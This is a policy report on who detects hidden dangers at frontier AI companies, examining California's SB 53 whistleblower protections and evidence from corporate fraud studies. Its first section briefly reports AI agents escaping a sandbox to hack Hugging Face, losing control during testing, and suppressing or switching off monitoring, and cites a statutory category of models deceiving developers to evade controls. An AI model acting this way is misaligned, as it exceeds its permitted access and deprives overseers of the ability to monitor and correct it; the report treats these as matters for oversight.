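# Who is best placed to detect dangerous practices at frontier AI companies?

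## What is a dangerous AI practice, and who is a "covered employee"?

A frontier developer is a company training the general-purpose AI models that require the most computation. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write code or operate other programs with little human direction. Much of what can go wrong with such a model happens first inside the company, during training, in tests before release, or while the company's own staff use it. Governments and the public learn about these events mainly from what the company chooses to publish. If the company hides a danger or fails to notice it, the danger has to come to light another way, often through an employee who could lose their job for speaking.

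Whistleblower law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for reporting something. California has a version written for AI. It is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law's special protection for reports of catastrophic risk applies only to "covered employees", roughly the people whose job is to deal with the risk of serious AI accidents. This restriction makes most sense if they are also the people most likely to see and understand a hidden danger. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of danger.

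### Six practices that can stay hidden

In this report, a dangerous practice is conduct by a frontier developer that raises the chance of serious harm or hides how high that chance already is. Six kinds are relevant to this report.

1. Misleading public statements about risk. The company describes its models or safeguards as safer than its own records show. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he called the company's promises about safety deceptive, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.
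2. Safety tests skipped, cut short or misreported. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. An outside group can see that a document is missing. It cannot see whether anyone ran the test.
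3. Incidents not recognised or not reported. Bonta's complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), puts the number of times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing at more than 80, by the company's own admission to investigators. OpenAI had made 27 of them public.
4. Weak security of models and infrastructure. The most valuable thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training; anyone who copies them has the model. Servers, passwords and the sealed-off test environments known as sandboxes need protection too.
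5. Risky training or internal use of unreleased models. A company may give a model that no outsider has seen wide access to its own code and computers. In October 2026, Boone notes, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.
6. Release despite a known danger. Managers have results showing that a safeguard fails, or that a model gives real help with a weapon, and they launch anyway.

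One event can involve several of these practices. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. This was both a security failure and a risky use of unreleased models. The practices also differ in intent. Someone who makes a misleading statement usually knows it is misleading, whereas an incident that nobody recognised has no culprit and nobody is keeping it secret.

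### How a hidden practice comes to light

The detection chain has four steps, which must happen in order. Someone comes across the evidence (exposure), someone understands that it points to danger or wrongdoing (recognition), someone tells a person or body able to act (report), and someone with access to the records confirms that the account is true (verification).

Suppose a company has publicly promised a two-week test of whether each new model can help build a biological weapon, and a product manager cuts the test to three days to meet a launch date. The technician running the test sees the new schedule but has never read the promise, and so is exposed to the dangerous practice without recognizing it. A colleague on the policy team knows the promise but never sees the schedule. The practice stays hidden until the two happen to share what they know. One of them must then be willing to report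 it to a superior or the attorney general, and an investigator must obtain the test logs and check the dates.

The chance that a practice comes to light is the product of the chances at each step, given that the steps before it succeeded:

P(detection) = P(exposure) × P(recognition) × P(report) × P(verification)

If each of the four steps succeeds four times in five, the chain succeeds about 41 percent of the time. If one step succeeds one time in ten, no improvement elsewhere can lift the total above 10 percent. Protection against retaliation mainly helps with the report step, by making it less risky to speak up. It can't help people report evidence they never saw, so it matters a good deal whom the law covers.

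### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A developer is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

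"Catastrophic risk" is a narrower term than it sounds. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
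- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government is outside the definition, and so is information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. So is a cyberattack that a human directs, however large, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation.)

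The statute then lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the whistleblower chapter they are:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authority, and death, injury or property damage follows;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside any test built to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

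The wording is slightly different for the incidents that companies must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of weights counts as one of these incidents only if it leads to death or bodily injury; property damage is not enough. This difference affects who is a covered employee.

### Two tiers of protection

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That status matters because California protects employees of frontier developers in two tiers.

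The first tier of protection covers every employee. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53 and applies to all industries, forbids retaliation against an employee who reports to a government agency or a superior what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. SB 53 leaves this protection intact and widens what it covers by creating new legal duties that a company can breach.

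The second tier, which applies only to covered employees, also protects them when they report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services.

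Whether an employee must be a "covered employee" to have SB 53's protection depends on the practice they report. Any frontier developer breaks SB 53 if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith, so any employee can safely report one to the authorities. Any employee can also safely tell the authorities if a company fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 sets no technical standards for testing, security or internal use, but it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they handle them and to comply with it. Skipping a test is therefore a breach if the developer promised the test in its framework, but may not be if the framework was vague. SB 53 doesn't forbid releasing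 a model with a known danger. If the framework permits the release, SB 53 protects an engineer who reports that it could kill thousands of people only if the engineer is a covered employee.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director from reports in which they are accused. LawAI points out that a good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause, and then loses anonymity, may have no claim under this section.

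The rules in court favour the employee. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Judges can order interim relief and award legal fees. The state's fines for retaliation are small, though. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million when a large frontier developer breaches its transparency duties.

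### Who is "responsible" for the risk?

The statute does not define how much responsibility makes someone a "covered employee." LawAI describes a narrow reading in which the term covers only a company's safety team, or only the team members who work on catastrophic risk. At a large company, that could be a few dozen people.

The broad reading starts from the first critical safety incident on the list, theft of model weights that causes loss of property. Everyone in information security is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk of theft, so the covered group would include the people who manage passwords, servers and access rights. LawAI thinks it could amount to a substantial share of the workforce. The incident-reporting definition lacks the words about property, so if the whistleblower chapter used it, security staff would have to argue that their work prevents thefts that injure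 people.

LawAI leans towards a broad reading of "covered employee", at least for people whose work touches AI safety in some way, and expects that a court may have to decide. Under one clause, the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which supports covering the security engineer. However, legislators replaced "employee" with "covered employee" late in the process, and a court will presume that they meant to exclude some employees.

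Until a court rules on who counts as a covered employee, companies in practice decide first. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending a written notice once a year that each recipient acknowledges. A company that chooses the written notice has to decide who gets one. An engineer there who never receives it can fairly suspect that the company would dispute that they are covered.

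Neither tier covers contractors, whatever their duties, although LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

### Does protection begin before or after the harm?

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported in December 2025 that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem they raise has already caused injury or death, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. Its comparison of SB 53 with other safety laws lists employees as "not protected" before harm occurs. LawAI reads the law as encouraging employees to come forward before a concern turns into concrete harm. When the Public Press asked Wiener, he thought the protection would apply "before or after" harm.

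The official text supports LawAI and Wiener. Section 1107.1(a) protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which is by definition a foreseeable risk. Nothing need have happened yet, and the employee's prediction need not be correct. The clause does not mention the four critical safety incidents, three of which involve actual harm. The whistleblower chapter uses them to define who is a covered employee, and even there the test is responsibility for the *risk* of incidents. The newspaper seems to have mistaken a list used to determine who may report for a list of what they may report.

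The criticism is partly right. If a company has broken no law, SB 53 does not protect even a covered employee who warns of an accident that would kill ten people, because such an accident does not count as a catastrophic risk. Harm also matters in the first tier, because the duty to report incidents mostly depends on it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but if it had not, an ordinary employee could not have pointed to a breach of the incident-reporting rule. A covered employee with reasonable grounds to see the break-in as a sign of catastrophic danger could still have reported it as one.

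### How the protected group shrank

Wiener's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended extending protection to contractors and third parties. The state Senate had already passed SB 53, then a whistleblower bill, on 28 May (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). In July Wiener expanded it into a transparency bill, drawing on the experts' recommendations.

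The July draft protected both employees and contractors, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A separate clause covered outside firms that provide services for assessing or managing catastrophic risk, and their staff. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced all of these categories with the "covered employee". The table compares the July draft with the law that Newsom signed.

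| | Draft of July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report catastrophic danger | Employees, contractors, outside safety firms and their staff | Covered employees |
| What they must reasonably believe | Company's activities pose a catastrophic risk | Company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Size of harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
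| Source of harm | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if death, injury or property damage follows |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test for deception | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |

Of these changes, only the lower casualty figure widened the law. It is unclear who asked for the others. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies had worried about insiders revealing trade secrets. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved.

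### The law in December 2026

The account above follows SB 53 as Newsom signed it in September 2025. Pressure to change the law grew after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditing (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*). On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and on 30 September he signed more bills.

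Federal action could override SB 53, which gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Neither the order nor the draft bill repeals SB 53. In November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, still described California as being at the beginning of implementation. By then New York and Illinois had also passed frontier AI laws.

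Nobody outside government can yet tell how often covered employees use their protection. The attorney general's first anonymised summary of their reports is not due until 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

It is also hard to say which companies the law covers. On 26 January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. A month earlier the San Francisco Public Press had described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Both could be reasonable, because the test depends on the amount of computing used in training, which companies often keep private, and SB 53 creates no register. Training runs have grown since January, so Anthropic, Google and Meta very probably qualify by now. The legislature anticipated this difficulty. When the state's Department of Technology recommends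 changes to these definitions, which it must do by 1 January 2027, it has to consider whether anyone other than the developer can check who falls under them. For now, an employee thinking of reporting a danger that breaks no law may have to guess both their employer's status and their own.

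## Who uncovers corporate fraud?

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to people whose job is to deal with a danger. We can check whether such people usually uncover hidden wrongdoing by looking at corporate fraud, which has had official detectors for decades. US securities law requires public companies to have outside auditors check their accounts, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), polices what they tell investors. If having the job mattered most for detection, auditors and the SEC would expose most frauds.

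*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identifies who first brought each fraud to light at large US companies accused of fraud between 1996 and 2004. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Auditors and the SEC together accounted for 26 of these, and employees for another 26.

### How the economists identified the first detector

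The study starts from lawsuits. When a large US company's share price falls sharply, specialist law firms sue on behalf of shareholders almost automatically, so a fraud that matters to investors nearly always leaves a class action behind it. A Stanford database held 2,171 such suits for the period. Many were frivolous, and Dyck and colleagues cut the list down:

- Keeping only US companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501 suits. Smaller companies may have too little money and insurance to attract lawyers.
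- Dropping suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and disputes that did not start with the company's managers left 230.
- In 14 of those, the company had made an optimistic forecast, could not have known that it would fail, and seemed to have settled to avoid bad publicity. Without them, 216 remained.

Even these 216 cases are only alleged frauds. Insurance for directors and officers does not pay out if a court finds them guilty of fraud, so companies settle before a verdict. Some of the cases may have been gross negligence or plain mistakes.

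For each case, the team read about 800 news articles. A law student and at least one of the economists coded the case separately, and a year later the economists coded every case again without looking at the earlier answers. They were looking for the person or organization that had set events in motion, which is often not the whistleblower later named in the press. The famous whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is an insider, Sherron Watkins, but the economists credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had already run an article by the reporter Jonathan Weil. As a check, they looked at share prices around the date when each detector came forward and found that prices fell by an average of 20 percent over two days. This suggests they had found the right moment, though they may still have credited the wrong person.

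Short sellers, traders who profit when a share price falls, were harder to identify because they have good reasons to hide that they spread bad news. The economists reassigned a case to short sellers if bets against the company in the three months before the news were more than three standard deviations above their level in the previous year. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. The rule is generous, since traders can expect bad news and bet on it without being the ones who expose it.

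The reassignment also explains a discrepancy in the paper. In the text, "internal governance", meaning the company's managers or board, accounts for 34 percent of the 216 detections. But 152 of the cases were detected externally, which leaves 64 internal ones, or 30 percent. The 34 percent is based on the original count of 74 internal cases, before the economists reassigned ten of them to short sellers.

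Dyck and colleagues leave the internal cases out of most of their analysis, because nobody can count the frauds that boards prevent or quietly correct. This leaves out useful evidence about covered employees. If an accountant takes a concern to the board, and the board corrects the accounts and tells investors, the case would probably be counted under internal governance rather than under employees.

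### Ten kinds of detector

The table shows who exposed the 152 external cases. The last column weights each case by the settlements and fines that followed, with the largest totals capped so that Enron and a few other cases do not dominate the results.

| Detector | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
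| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees uncovered the most fraud cases, but not by much. When Dyck and colleagues kept only the 112 cases with the clearest evidence, employees' share rose to 19 percent and short sellers' fell to 10 percent. The true share for employees could be even higher, because the researchers credited the media when an article gave no source for its information, and the journalist may have had a secret tip from inside the company. They acknowledge that this biases the count against employees.

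These figures are shares of cases and don't account for the groups' very different sizes. If a large company had 10,000 employees and 50 auditors (invented but plausible numbers), an individual auditor would be over a hundred times as likely to expose a fraud as an individual employee. "Best placed" can therefore refer to each member's chance of catching a fraud or to the number a group catches in total. The group whose members have the best individual chance may still catch fewer frauds than everyone else combined.

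### Learning of wrongdoing through ordinary work

The distribution fits none of the standard theories well. Legal scholars tend to expect auditors and the SEC to detect fraud because they have a mandate to do so, and these two groups account for 17 percent of the cases. Another theory is that law firms will find fraud because they can sue for a share of the settlement, and they found 3 percent. In finance theory, investors monitor companies because their money is at risk, and auditors and analysts help on their behalf. Investors, auditors and analysts together exposed 28 percent of the cases, almost all of them through auditors and analysts, while banks and other lenders exposed none.

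Dyck and colleagues think these theories overlook how hard it is to find things out. They draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, each of whom has some of it because of what they do. An analyst or short seller who suspects fraud has to study financial reports and industry trends, while someone inside the company may come across it in the course of other work. George Galatis, an engineer at the electricity company Northeast Utilities, encountered management's misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. Industry regulators have a similar advantage. An agency that inspects a drug company for other reasons can demand documents and find securities fraud in them, which may be why industry regulators and other agencies exposed twice as many cases as the SEC.

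To test this, the economists estimated which characteristics made one of the ten kinds of detector more likely than the others to uncover a given fraud. They used a conditional logit model, a standard method for choices among several options, and adjusted for how hard each fraud was to discover. The characteristics included a financial reward for exposing fraud, a possible career benefit, and inside access. Only auditors and employees had obtained most of their information from inside the company, so the economists counted only those two groups as having inside access.

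Inside access made someone 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who uncovered a fraud. A career incentive raised that likelihood by 11.5 points, and a financial reward raised it by 23 points.

The evidence for the access result is indirect, because it compares employees and auditors with eight other kinds of detector without measuring what any individual could see. In the raw counts, employees and auditors account for an average of 14 percent of cases per group, compared with 9 percent for the other kinds. Most of the 15-point effect appears only after the model accounts for incentives, which are assumed to differ between auditors and employees.

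When the economists weight the cases by size, the effect of access is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the effort of gathering information is a barrier in ordinary frauds, but not when the stakes are high enough to make it worthwhile for outsiders. Journalists' share of the cases exposed rises from 13 percent to 24 percent when weighted by size, which fits this conclusion because a big story helps their careers more than a small one. Of the journalists who exposed a fraud, 18 percent had a better job a year later, compared with 10 percent of colleagues in similar posts.

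But the statistical evidence that access stops mattering in large cases is weak. The estimated coefficient falls only from 0.60 to 0.46, while its margin of error grows by about 70 percent, as expected when a few large cases dominate. When the model also includes the legal and litigation theories, inside access remains significant even with the weights. The safer reading is that journalists do much better in large cases, but how much inside access still helps there is unclear from the data.

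### Why auditors did poorly

Auditors did not uncover the most fraud, even though they have training, a legal duty and access to the company's books. Part of the explanation is that they rely on what the company gives them. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four large accounting firms, who described an audit as an attestation that the accounts are accurate, based on information from the company itself. On that view, the purpose of an audit is not quite to find fraud.

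Auditors also had little incentive to expose fraud. Until 2002, managers usually chose the auditor. Of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud, half lost the client within about a year. Auditor turnover at large companies was normally 5 percent, and about 15 percent where someone else outside the company's governance had exposed the fraud. The economists found no significant gain in new clients to offset the loss.

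The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which Congress passed after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, changed several of these conditions. It barred audit firms from consulting for the companies they audit, put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and firing auditors, and required closer checks of internal controls. A new auditing standard that October gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. Auditors exposed 7 of the 114 frauds that ended before the Act (6 percent) and 9 of the 38 that ended afterwards (24 percent).

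The numbers are small, and the changes came so close together that the study cannot separate their effects. Some of the increase may also have been temporary, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed and hundreds of large companies had new auditors who were afraid of missing the next scandal. Still, a fourfold rise within a few years suggests that many auditors before 2002 could find more than they reported, or would have found more if they had looked harder. Their low share is therefore better evidence that specialists do less about wrongdoing when the company they watch can dismiss them than that they cannot see it. A covered employee also depends on the company.

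### Which employees came forward?

For covered employees, the most useful comparison would be between kinds of employee. Dyck and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they list the press-reported jobs of the people who came forward, and readers can sort that list by hand.

In 8 of the 26 cases where employees detected the fraud, they worked in finance or accounting. They include an assistant treasurer at Xerox, the finance chief of a division at the electronics manufacturer Solectron, and accounting staff at Cendant, a services company, who were integrating a newly acquired firm. In another 13 cases, the employees worked outside finance or were described too generally to tell. These include two engineers, a branch manager, a project manager, a management trainee, doctors, unionised maintenance workers and several executives. The list gives no job for the remaining 5. Nobody on the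 list has a title in compliance, internal audit or fraud prevention, the nearest equivalents of an AI company's safety team.

The list is weak evidence against protecting only specialists, because it depends on what newspapers chose to print. Compliance staff and internal auditors normally report to managers or the board, so their successes may be among the internal cases that the study sets aside. Nobody can say who was more likely to speak up without knowing how many people held each kind of job.

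If finance staff make up 2 percent of a company's workforce and account for 8 of the 21 cases in which the employee's job is described, each of them is roughly 30 times as likely to expose a fraud as a colleague in another department. That is a reason to protect finance staff in particular, but a law that protected only them would leave out the people behind the other 13 cases.

*Does financial pressure make a CFO less likely to blow the whistle?* (Doraisamy, 2020) describes a later study, led by Joseph Brazel, which found that finance managers are good at detecting signs of possible fraud but less likely to take their concerns outside the company when it is under pressure to meet financial targets. CFO Dive, a trade publication that interviewed Brazel, adds that executives with longer service were less likely to speak up, while finance chiefs with a background in accounting were much more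 likely to do so than those from finance or banking. Brazel attributes the accountants' greater willingness to their profession's code of conduct and its duty to the public. Expertise evidently helps managers recognize possible fraud, but whether they report it seems to depend on their profession and how much pressure the company is under.

### Tips about fraud against employers

A larger and more recent dataset covers fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 2,402 examiners in 143 countries and territories each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

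Tips uncovered 43 percent of these cases, and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15 percent. Tips have been the most common method in every edition since 1996. Examiners could choose more than one source for a tip, and they attributed 55 percent of tips to employees, 21 percent to customers, 11 percent to vendors and 14 percent to anonymous sources. Employee tips therefore uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases. External auditors uncovered 2 percent, compared with a tenth of the external cases in the older study.

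Formal controls uncovered as large a share of the frauds as tips did, although people often quote the 43 percent for tips as proof that tips work better. Internal audit, management review, document examination, account reconciliation, automated monitoring and surveillance, all deliberate checks by the organisation, also add up to 43 percent. Some of these methods are faster too. Frauds found through surveillance had typically lasted 6 months, and those found by automated monitoring 7, compared with 12 for tips. The comparison is not quite fair, because the methods may catch different kinds of fraud. Even so, the people and systems whose job is detection have a much better record in these figures than in Dyck and colleagues' table.

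The most likely reason is that the victims differ. Nine in ten of ACFE's cases involve theft or misuse of the employer's own assets, and only 6 percent involve false financial statements. An employer that is losing money wants its auditors to catch the fraud. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, managers had often misled investors and had strong reason to want the checks to fail. A frontier developer that conceals a danger from the public is in the same position as those managers.

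ACFE's breakdown of tips puts all employees in one category, so it cannot show whether a tip came from someone in accounts or in the warehouse. It does show that employees who told someone in person, instead of using a hotline or an online form, most often told their direct supervisor (32 percent).

### How much fraud stays hidden?

Both data sets omit frauds that nobody discovered, and Dyck and colleagues point out that frauds caught too early to become public are missing too. These gaps distort the comparison between detectors. If a company's internal auditors stop ten frauds within a month of each one starting, none leads to a shareholder lawsuit, and the auditors get no credit. The data can also make a group look better at detecting fraud than it is. Employees may have seen hundreds of frauds that they never reported, but the table includes only those they exposed. ACFE's survey is narrower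 still because it accepts only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

The same three economists later tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed companies, as a natural experiment. After Enron, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched them for the next scandal. The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

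The method needs two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. The rate of exposed fraud among those clients then equals the true rate for everyone, and the chance of detection under normal scrutiny is a simple ratio:

P(caught | fraud) = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

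For example, if 3 percent of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, compared with 1 percent of other companies, then fraud at the other companies had a one in three chance of being detected.

The estimated share of misconduct that comes to light depends on the kind of misconduct. It is 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose, 0.34 for serious corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action. The economists trust the first two figures most, because new auditors could find nearly all such problems but would be much less likely to find, say, a secret agreement to fix prices. Combining these two figures gives a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three stay hidden. The economists then apply this estimate to securities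 fraud as a whole. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a fraud that later came to light, which implies that about 10 percent were committing one, discovered or not.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies. Despite Andersen's reputation, the economists found no sign on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 that its clients had been more fraudulent. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. The second assumption, that the search after Enron exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients, is almost certainly false. If some frauds remained hidden, the true chance of detection is below one in three. The estimate's main weakness is that part of it rests on few cases, including only 21 frauds that auditors helped to expose.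 It also applies to US companies around 2001, and the economists do not claim to know whether Sarbanes-Oxley improved matters.

Missing two in three frauds is a high failure rate for a system with auditors, regulators, analysts and a financial press, and it is unlikely to be because too few people saw the evidence. Dyck and colleagues observed in their earlier paper that few frauds, if any, can take place without several employees knowing about them and often helping. If that is true of undetected frauds too, someone inside the company had usually seen the evidence, and either did not recognise it or did not report it to anyone who acted.

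## Do rewards and legal protection bring out people who know?

If several employees know about most frauds, and two frauds in three stay hidden, many of the people who know are probably keeping quiet. A law can pay them to report, or it can protect them from retaliation if they do. SB 53 offers only protection. The US has paid people to report fraud since 1863, when Congress passed the False Claims Act because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. Under the act, anyone who knows of a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit.

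### How a qui tam suit works

Suppose a hospital company bills the government for $10 million of treatment that no patient received, and a billing clerk notices. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, describe five steps, which for the clerk would go like this:

1. The clerk files a complaint with a federal court under seal, which means that only the government learns of it. If the clerk discusses the case in public, the judge can dismiss it. The Act also bars suits that repeat an earlier suit or facts already in the open, so there is a reason to be quick.
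2. The Justice Department investigates without the company's knowledge. It has 60 days, but it can ask for six-month extensions, and most cases stay sealed for about two years.
3. The department decides whether to join the suit, which it does in about a quarter of cases. If it declines, the clerk can carry on alone.
4. The seal comes off and the two sides litigate, for 1.3 years on average. The company can settle at any point.
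5. If the clerk wins, the company owes three times the government's loss, here $30 million, plus a penalty for each false bill. The clerk keeps 15 to 25 percent if the department joined and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

Excluding penalties, the clerk would receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the government joined the suit, or between $7.5 million and $9 million if it didn't. The smaller share is usually the better prospect, because a suit is much more likely to end in a settlement when the government has joined.

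The government can also end a suit it did not join. Brook Jackson worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government declined to join the suit and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a burden to litigate. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge Willett (2026) explained in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the suit belongs to the government even when a private person brings it.

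Whistleblowers filed 12,643 suits between 1987 and 2018, or 71 percent of all suits under the Act, and collected more than $7 billion.

### Do employees report more when they can be paid?

The Act pays only when the government is the victim, so it gives employees a financial reason to report fraud in some industries but not in others. Dyck and colleagues used this difference to test whether money makes employees more likely to report. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds revealed by sources outside management (7 of 17). In all other industries, they exposed 14 percent (19 of 135).

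The economists considered two other explanations. Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, or health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people can see what executives do. Companies with more layers did have fewer employee whistleblowers, but the gap between health care and other industries remained after adjusting for both factors.

The gap still rests on seven cases. If other people had exposed two of them first, the employees' share in health care would have been 29 percent. The comparison is also between industries, so it doesn't separate people who sued for a reward from people who did not. Seven companies on the economists' list of employee whistleblowers appear to be in health care, and the list records a qui tam suit for four. At HealthSouth, one of the other three, the whistleblower was a vice president who seems to have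 wanted to limit his own legal liability and received a 27-month prison sentence. At another, PhyCor, doctors wanted better working conditions.

Two other figures from the same paper are weaker evidence than they appear. The 23-point effect of a financial reward comes from a category that combines health-care employees with short sellers, and short sellers account for 22 of its 29 cases, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if a law paid employees. The average payment of $46.7 million to successful qui tam whistleblowers comes from three awards, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Donald McLendon is named in both $35 million awards, which may be one award counted twice.

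Dey and colleagues have much better data, covering 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts, each covering a different group of states, made rulings that raised the likely payout to whistleblowers. One ruling limited the government's power to block settlements in suits it had not joined, another let whistleblowers claim more than the amount in their first complaint, and the third allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss. The study is close to an experiment because it compares what happened in those courts after the rulings with what happened elsewhere.

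Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where the rewards had grown. Filings did not fall by a matching amount in other courts, so whistleblowers were not simply choosing friendlier courts. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 percent longer. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. Dey and colleagues conclude that the larger rewards brought in useful information.

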